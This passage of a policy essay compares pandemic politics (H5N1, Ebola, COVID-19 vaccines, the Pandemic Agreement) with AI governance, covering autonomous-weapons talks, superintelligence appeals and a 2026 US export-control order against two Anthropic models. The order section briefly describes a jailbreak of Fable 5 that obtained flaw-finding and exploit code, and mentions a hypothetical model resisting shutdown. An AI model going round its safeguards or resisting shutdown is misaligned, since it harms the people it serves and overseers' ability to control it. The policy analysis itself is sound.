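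Both sides talked about security. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, a 2007 proposal for ending the dispute, notes that WHO and many governments saw pandemic flu as a security threat, and warns that some might take Indonesia's refusal to the Security Council. Holbrooke, who had pressed the Council to act on AIDS, condemned the refusal in a 2008 newspaper article as a danger to global health. Supari suspected that the United States could use the samples to make biological weapons. She offered no good evidence, but once both sides saw the virus as a security matter, each had a reason to distrust the other.

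Both sides also had more ordinary motives. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* says Indonesia wanted affordable medicines and its own manufacturing, and that Supari also wanted Indonesians to see her standing up to powerful foreigners. Western governments feared that giving in to "viral blackmail" would set a precedent.

Warnings about security did not settle the dispute. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which works as follows:

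1. Countries send samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic to laboratories in WHO's network.
2. A vaccine maker that wants the samples signs a binding contract with WHO.
3. It chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price.
4. Companies that use the network also pay about half its running costs, originally about $28 million a year in total.

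No flu pandemic has yet tested these contracts, and a government might still stop a factory on its territory from exporting doses. The framework also covers only influenza. But by withholding something valuable, Indonesia won poor countries a better deal than they had obtained by asking. In the interview *Marion Koopmans*, the Dutch virologist says withholding data is "not the way forward", though she thinks Indonesia had a point about affordability. Both judgements seem right. If the virus had started spreading easily between people while Indonesia was bargaining, Indonesians would have been among the first to die.

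### Ebola in West Africa

*Between Securitisation and Neglect* describes how some health officials had worried about Ebola as a global danger since the 1990s, while others saw it as one more fever of the central African rainforest. It also mentions genetic evidence that fears of a rapidly changing super-virus were overblown. In 2014 the disease spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. By 18 September it had killed more than 2,600 people, and that day the Security Council declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security in resolution 2177, which about 130 countries co-sponsored.

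After the resolution, the United States sent about 3,000 troops to Liberia, and in December Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds for use at home and abroad. The resolution can't explain all of this, because President Obama had announced the deployment two days before it passed. American aid workers had already fallen ill, and a man died of Ebola in Dallas in October, while Congress was preparing for elections. Those events would have frightened politicians even without the resolution.

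Much of the help also came too late in an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people across the region. The American military built 11 treatment units in Liberia, but the units treated only 28 Ebola patients because infections had fallen sharply by the time most of them opened. Liberians had helped slow the disease by isolating the sick and changing how they buried the dead.

Resolution 2177 also asked governments to lift travel restrictions on the affected countries. The following month, Australia and Canada stopped issuing most visas to people from those countries. Canada did so even though it had been a leader of the human security movement.

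*Health security*, a 2025 article, cites the West African Ebola outbreak as the most notable case in which security framing put national agendas ahead of a full public health response. The Democratic Republic of Congo later provided a rough comparison, when measles killed more than 6,000 people in 2019 and Ebola killed about 2,200 between 2018 and 2020. By January 2020, WHO and its partners had raised $27.6 million for the measles response and were asking for $40 million more, while the World Bank alone had offered up to $300 million against Ebola. Part of the difference is reasonable, since Ebola kills most of the people it infects and is expensive to contain. But measles also frightened people in rich countries less, because most of them had been vaccinated as children.

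### COVID-19 and the race for vaccines

On 11 January 2020, Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the first public genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, which let companies start designing vaccines within days. Officials did not like the release and closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification".

The US health and defence departments jointly ran Operation Warp Speed, the country's vaccine programme, which spent more than $10 billion. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in under a year. Thousands of Americans were dying every week, which gave the government reason enough to act without anyone calling the virus a security threat.

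Rich countries bought Covid-19 vaccines for themselves first. In the *BMJ*, Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's population. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its people about five times over if every vaccine worked. Early orders were partly justified, because nobody knew which vaccines would succeed and the money helped companies build factories. But the same contracts made other countries wait longer for doses.

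COVAX, a scheme that WHO ran with two vaccine organisations, was supposed to prevent this. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped its billionth only in mid-January 2022. It had raised money later than the rich countries did, and its main supplier was in India, which restricted exports in March 2021 as its own hospitals filled up. Canada also took doses from COVAX, despite its other contracts.

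Researchers have tried to estimate how many people died because of the unequal supply:

- Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that almost 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.
- Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick put the figure at 1.3 million if countries had shared vaccines according to need.

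The two estimates address different questions, so they do not contradict each other. Both come from models, and some poor countries would have struggled to use extra doses because they lacked refrigerators, nurses or public trust. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the annual number of deaths from small arms.

Any elected government would find it hard to send vaccine abroad while its own citizens were dying, and a supporter of human security in office would face the same voters. These deaths therefore can't be blamed on national security language alone. Canada's orders suggest that whether a government shares depends less on the framing it favours than on whether it has to give up something scarce.

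Countries that shared information did not always fare well either. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union restricted travel from the region. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions punished it for being good at genetic sequencing. Such restrictions give governments a reason to delay reporting new variants.

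### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It extends the idea behind the flu framework to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which they have not been able to agree on.

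No country can sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until WHO member states finalize its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. In May 2026 member states gave themselves another year to finish the annex. In November WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that they were aiming for the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

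Buder describes two rival designs. Under the African countries' "federated model", the countries that supply samples and raw data would keep control of them, and companies would accept binding obligations early. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Both include binding contracts, so the two sides differ mostly on who must sign what, and when. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that blanket obligations from the earliest stages of research could slow scientists, burden small companies and push users to get their data elsewhere.

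That last point is serious, because a company can now make a vaccine from a genetic sequence without ever handling the virus. Pakistan, speaking for its region at the November talks, replied that availability somewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access, and that "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is Indonesia's argument, put more politely. But a country's bargaining power still depends on what it can make. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* notes that Brazil and Namibia both have benefit-sharing laws, but that Brazil's drug industry puts it in a stronger position.

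The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left WHO in January 2026. It instead makes its own health agreements with other countries under its America First Global Health Strategy. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 35 countries had signed one by September 2026. Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused, mainly because the United States wanted sensitive health data.

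Zambia held out and signed in October only after the two governments had removed the clauses on patient data and specimens. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the United States will contribute $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia $975 million. American officials evidently wanted the deal even without the samples. But if the United States can get samples from countries that accepted such terms, American drug companies will have less reason to sign contracts with WHO.

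### Whose diseases get the money?

Together, the episodes support the first claim fairly well. Alarm about Ebola and COVID-19 brought in large sums quickly, and security arguments probably helped with AIDS. Fear and compassion would have raised some of the money without security arguments, though.

The second claim is right about diseases but doubtful about countries. *Framing health and foreign policy* argues that funding for HIV and pandemic flu is out of proportion to the harm they do because politicians see them as security risks. Gupta and colleagues' figures suggest that the countries Americans fear most get less health aid. Donors seem to fund work against diseases they might catch, wherever those occur, so measles patients in Congo get less help.

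Akhavein, Sheel and colleagues (2025), in *How health securitisation shapes health system priorities*, reviewed 51 articles and found that security framing can mobilise funds, but can also lead officials to overemphasise one disease or to abuse their power over marginalised people. They draw attention to people who are affected by security arguments that were not aimed at them. Their method allowed them to infer outcomes that no study had reported, so the review is better at explaining how these effects happen than how often. *Governing health through security in the Philippines*, which draws on 25 interviews, found that decisions became more centralised, soldiers became involved in health policy, and local health workers had more reports to fill in for donors.

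*The Global Health Policies of the EU and its Member States* finds that officials more often describe security as protecting the donor's own population than as protecting individuals everywhere. The pandemic record is therefore a much better test of national security arguments than of human security ones.

### What this predicts for AI

Governments will probably share warnings about AI more readily than anything else, because warning others requires them to give up little. The American proposal for a joint system with China to report AI incidents fits this pattern. Governments are likely to keep quiet when an incident reveals what their own systems can do, as they did with HIV rates in their armies. And if the first country to report a dangerous failure loses access to foreign chips or customers, the next one will hesitate, as countries might hesitate to report a new variant after the travel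 bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron. A good reporting system would therefore limit how other countries may respond to a report. But it shouldn't offer complete immunity, because a lab that reports an accident, unlike South Africa with Omicron, has often caused it.

Access to protective models looks more like access to vaccines. A model that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software would be most useful where there are few specialists, but governments would probably serve their own hospitals first, then their allies'. AI is easier to share than vaccines in one way, because a developer can run more copies of a model much faster than a company can build a vaccine factory. But attackers want such a model too, so a government could keep refusing to share it long after any shortage had ended.

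Developers could avoid part of this problem by keeping the model on their own computers, checking foreign hospitals' software there and sending back fixes. They could promise 10% of their capacity for this work in an emergency, following the flu framework. COVAX's experience suggests that they should sign this commitment before the emergency, and that governments should promise not to block the service.

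Methods for keeping AI systems under control should be the easiest to share. A loss of control abroad would endanger Americans too, so even a purely self-interested US government would want Chinese developers to have good safety methods, unless those methods also made Chinese systems more powerful.

Countries that supply data to AI companies will find it harder to repeat Indonesia's success. Indonesia had virus samples that no one else could provide. AI companies have already copied much of the text on the public internet, so one country's refusal would change little. A government has more to bargain with if it holds large sets of medical records or recordings of a language that few people write down. The Zambian deal shows that a fairly poor country can refuse to hand over such data and still get help, at least when the other side has other reasons to agree.

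Countries that only suffer harm have nothing to withhold, so they are the least likely to receive anything. COVAX also offers a modest precedent for compensation. It set up a fund for people in 92 poorer countries and territories who suffered serious side effects from its vaccines, and paid for it with a small levy on each dose. Victims did not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar levy on AI developers could compensate a clinic in Kenya after an AI-assisted attack without years of litigation abroad. The clinic would still have to show that an AI system was involved, which may be difficult if the attackers hid the evidence.

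## Autonomous weapons and superintelligence: the landmine model tried on AI

In 2012 some of the people who had won the landmine ban began a campaign against autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The founders of the campaign, Stop Killer Robots, included Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, whose chair, Jody Williams, had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign. The founders wanted a treaty before armies came to depend on the weapons. They argued that a machine should not decide to kill someone, and that if it killed the wrong person there might be nobody to hold responsible.

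A landmine is already a crude autonomous weapon, because nobody chooses its victim. This comparison helps campaigners against autonomous weapons, but it also exposes a weakness in their case. Unlike a mine, an autonomous drone might eventually be able to tell a soldier from a child.

### A decade of talks

Governments took up autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where earlier talks had failed to ban mines. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Members did agree in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, but few armies badly wanted these weapons, and lasers for aiming and measuring distance stayed legal.

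According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the members in the talks on autonomous weapons agree that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Support is growing for a two-tier rule, which would ban any weapon that an army could not use lawfully and restrict the rest. The members still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

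Some of their arguments over small points of wording would decide how much a treaty covered. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because a looser one might cover guided missiles. New Zealand and Britain think selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the talks too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most others feared the word would exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property.

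No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved one by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations record, while China and Israel were among those abstaining. In the full Assembly, support rose from 152 states that year to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The committee's vote in 2025 was 156 to 5, again with 8 abstentions, and 163 states voted in favour in October 2026.

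The United States did not oppose the resolution in 2023 or 2024. In November 2025, it voted with Russia against two other resolutions on military AI, one of them about the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were among the states that abstained in 2024, and all four later left the mine ban. But fear of Russia does not determine a country's position on autonomous weapons. Finland also left the mine ban, yet in September 2025 it joined 41 other states in asking to move towards negotiations on these weapons.

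### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. The best chance to meet it was the CCW's five-yearly review conference in Geneva. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

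The proposal did not survive the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and attended the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in brackets and listed weaker alternatives, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
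3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still promised to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but left open whether it would be binding.
4. By 3.30 a.m., after reported Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Guterres had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message quoted in Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) confirms that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument, and that the members will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

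This is a small step, although the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". The experts could write only "elements of an instrument" under their previous mandate, and now they can write the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can still block it at the end, as they helped to block progress at the previous review conference in 2021. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that technology is moving faster than diplomacy (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

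### Why some states resist a treaty

The American government says the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, so it prefers something closer to guidelines. Russia, India and Turkey agree. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over six months, and the government formally approached at least six countries to win support for it (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

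The argument would be stronger if governments agreed on what existing law requires. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think it already implies human control and judgment over an attack. The United States considers human control and judgment useful guidance but not a legal duty. Austria and the United States would therefore disagree about whether a drone could lawfully attack on its own. Existing law also covered landmines before 1997, and governments still decided that a specific ban was necessary.

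Another argument, about cheating, comes from the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both might be safer if neither armed. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes him after the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI from a separate series of summits. The Netherlands had started the series partly to bring new momentum to the subject.

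Inspections can sometimes solve a prisoner's dilemma, but they would be difficult here because autonomy depends largely on software. A drone that needs a pilot's approval today could attack on its own after an update, and an inspector who examined it in a hangar might see no difference. This is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on catching every cheat, but a weaker one to a ban on weapons that an army would be unwise to use anyway. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Such a weapon might attack the troops who launched it, so a general could support this ban on military grounds alone.

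Opponents of a treaty also speak of protecting people. In 2018 the American government told the CCW's members that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for example by making weapons more accurate. That is plausible for some uses, and a defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to react faster than a person can. But neither point shows that an army should let software choose which people to kill in a town.

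Russia has been more direct, arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The American government has such interests too. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that in its 2025 National Security Strategy, the government vows that the country will dominate autonomous weapons. That ambition gives it a strong reason to find the existing law sufficient.

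### Leaving the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could do what Canada did with mines and negotiate without the states that object. They could do this through the General Assembly or outside the UN entirely (Bruun and colleagues). Campaigners were already considering a separate process after the 2021 conference (Amnesty International UK). Groups of states in Latin America and Africa have since issued joint statements calling for regulation (Project Ploughshares, *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*). Yet in 2025 most governments still preferred the CCW.

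Their patience is understandable, because a treaty without the main military powers would do little for people in the wars those powers fight. If Russia stayed out, for example, Ukrainians would still face its drones. Armies are also becoming more interested in autonomous weapons, whereas many were already losing interest in mines when the mine ban was negotiated.

A treaty among willing states could still protect people from their own governments. The CCW talks deal mainly with the law of war, but when 96 states met in New York in May 2025 for informal consultations, many welcomed the chance to discuss police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups. Willing states could, for example, promise never to let a police drone choose whom to shoot. The treaty would be much smaller than the one the campaigners want, but no state could veto it.

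### Superintelligence: two appeals and a bill

Campaigners on superintelligence have borrowed less from the landmine movement. They have gathered signatures from famous people and drafted prohibitions, but they have no forum like the CCW in which to negotiate. Two appeals came out in the autumn of 2025, and an American bill followed a year later.

| | What it would do | Whose safety it concerns | Who backed it |
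|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Have governments agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they will not allow | Mostly people, including children, workers and victims of human rights abuses, with national and international security also on the list | More than 200 public figures, ten of them Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations at its launch |
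| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | People's freedom and dignity, national security, and humanity's survival | More than 100,000 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former head of the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff |
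| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026, not law) | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | The nation, in the language of a later speech by its Senate sponsor | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar |

The Statement on Superintelligence mixes all three kinds of concern in a single sentence. This probably helped it attract people as different as a retired admiral and a human rights campaigner, who could sign for different reasons. Its demand for public support also fits the human security tradition, but it doesn't specify which public must agree. Americans might approve a project that most of the world opposed.

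People who call AI a national emergency can disagree about whether the United States should race to build it. Sanders has turned to national language to argue for a policy that would slow the country's own AI companies. In a Senate speech in early December 2026, he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek. Aschenbrenner also thinks AI is a national emergency, but he concludes that the United States must build superintelligence first.

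A ban on superintelligence is hard to define. If a law prohibits only the finished system, officials may not recognise one until it is too late to stop it. The bill's "precursor" traits are meant to catch such a system earlier, but they could also catch products that people already use. In November, Reason magazine claimed in a headline that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would target the step that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear most, though a regulator would still have to decide how much help researchers could get from their own models.

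The Red Lines appeal set a deadline, as the Ottawa process did, but governments have only weeks left and have not reached the agreement the appeal called for. Canada's foreign minister set the Ottawa deadline, whereas the Red Lines deadline comes from a petition, which does not oblige any minister to act.

### Who has a seat at the UN

Countries outside the AI race now have a place to discuss it. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises the evidence without telling governments what to do. Its 40 members serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country, and include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who both signed the Red Lines appeal. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil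 society, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules or compel a company to reveal what its models can do.

The main AI powers have taken very different positions on the two bodies. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, and the White House had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" the previous September. China voted for the panel. It has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai, so its support for international institutions may be partly self-interested.

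Agreement on the UN's role soon weakened. On 25 November 2026, another Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's part in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and European countries objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). European governments had backed the panel, so they presumably objected more to this draft than to the idea of UN work on AI. Still, the draft won fewer than half the votes that the autonomous weapons resolution had received a month earlier. Governments seem more willing to support rules for a particular kind of weapon than to agree on who should discuss AI in general.

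### Which parts of the landmine method carried over

The campaign against autonomous weapons built a coalition like the landmine movement's, put the same emphasis on civilians, and won over most of the world's governments, but unlike that movement it has not had survivors. Before the November conference, Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon. Activists say armed drones have attacked targets on their own in a few cases. Even if such attacks become common, the victims may be hard to identify, because a family whose house a drone has destroyed cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose it, whereas people who step on mines know what injured them.

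The campaigners have not had enough support from soldiers either. Probably few officers consider autonomous drones as dispensable as mines. The UN's scientific panel cannot investigate the question because its remit excludes military AI.

The panel could do for superintelligence what the ICRC's study did for mines by examining whether developers know how to control it. Ministers would take a negative finding more seriously if engineers at the leading labs endorsed it. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, have already signed the Red Lines appeal.

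Both efforts still need a government willing to start talks without the strongest states. Austria or Brazil could host talks on autonomous weapons next year. Similar talks on superintelligence would achieve less, because nearly all the leading labs are in the United States and China. Of the three proposals, only the Sanders and Casar bill would bind American labs directly.

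## What governments have done about AI in the name of national security

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to take an American lab's best model offline. It normally uses these rules to keep weapons technology and advanced chips from hostile countries, and it didn't need a new law to apply them to the model. It lifted the controls less than three weeks later, but the episode is the clearest test so far of what happens when officials act on the national security framing.

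### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend software and networks. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

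On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the government that night or the next morning. Events on Friday 12 June then moved quickly:

1. Early in the day, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them said.
2. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat.
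3. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was gone by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Dawn report based on a copy Reuters had seen. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for using the military intelligence rule, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but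 knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export.

The order did not fit the stated danger well. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so most of the people it cut off were in friendly countries or the United States. There is some reason for a broad rule, since a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a customer in Canada, but the same officer could also pose as an American.

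### Was there an emergency?

Anthropic complied with the directive and disputed the evidence for it the same night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known.

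Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these results are right, the order could not have kept this ability from China.

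Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to play down the problem. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Officials complained at least as much about the company's attitude. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for fixes seriously and had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was away at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat or that the company had refused to fix anything. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports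 that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said the government acted reluctantly after Amodei refused.

A government should worry about a lab that dismisses warnings, because the next one may be serious. That concern is a reason for inspections or a deadline, but Lutnick's letter was about foreign spies.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and that this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment explaining why it had to act within hours.

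Some observers suspected another motive, because earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Nobody outside the government can settle the matter. Secrecy creates this problem even when officials are honest, because outsiders cannot tell a real emergency from a pretext.

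### Who had a say

Amazon, the other companies that called, and officials in the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department all had a say. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licences, but Kessler said the government had not conducted an interagency review and did not need one for this type of letter.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions about what had happened. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same ability, who had done the technical tests, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

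Allied governments had less warning than Amazon's competitors. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The order also shut out people who defend networks in other countries. On 26 June, Lutnick again allowed some use of Mythos 5, but only by American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone asked which hospitals abroad had lost a tool for finding security flaws, as an official who started from human security would have.

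Securitisation theory does not describe this episode very well. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the order as a step towards securitising AI development, but in the theory a speaker persuades an audience before taking exceptional measures. Lutnick wrote privately to one company, and the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later, after the models had gone offline.

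### What the government got for lifting the order

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

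Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models, along with staff and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them.

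These results are useful. Some might have come without the order, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and says officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair legal process. But rival companies tend to put off work like agreeing on a shared scale for jailbreaks, and the order gave them a reason to act sooner.

It also made voluntary review harder for companies to refuse. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that route. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios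 as a "de-facto licensing regime". Licensing may well be a good idea for models this capable, but a company applying for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and appeal a refusal.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules for how the government could restrict AI models. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would judge the danger, and the export control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to state in writing that it had found "broad, ongoing harm" and inform Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

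Public criteria and a written finding would have helped in June. The 30-day limit would have made no direct difference, because Anthropic had its model back after 19 days. Requiring ongoing harm is too strict for the gravest dangers. If CAISI found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or would resist attempts to shut it down, the government should be able to act before anyone is hurt. Congress could instead ask for written evidence that severe harm is likely, and let a court review it quickly.

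The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop disclosing information if their own disclosures can trigger a shutdown, a problem diplomats would recognise from epidemics. The proposal therefore says the threshold for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

### New names for two safety institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which later built the Zero Energy test network. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He complained at the time that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security",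 and a year later he cited national security to restrict a commercial product.

The main technical work continued after both changes. The British institute has funded research on keeping AI systems under human control, published the Zero Energy results, and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. CAISI still tests American models and now also assesses foreign ones, beginning with a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025.

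Work on bias was the clearest loss under the new British remit, which left problems such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition to other bodies. Equality law and ordinary regulators might handle these problems better than an institute of specialists in advanced models, provided the regulators have the staff. An agency's money and authority probably matter more than its name. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director, and CAISI has no power to restrict a model. The export control bureau, which does have that power, was asking Congress in July to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

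### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In distillation, a developer puts large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

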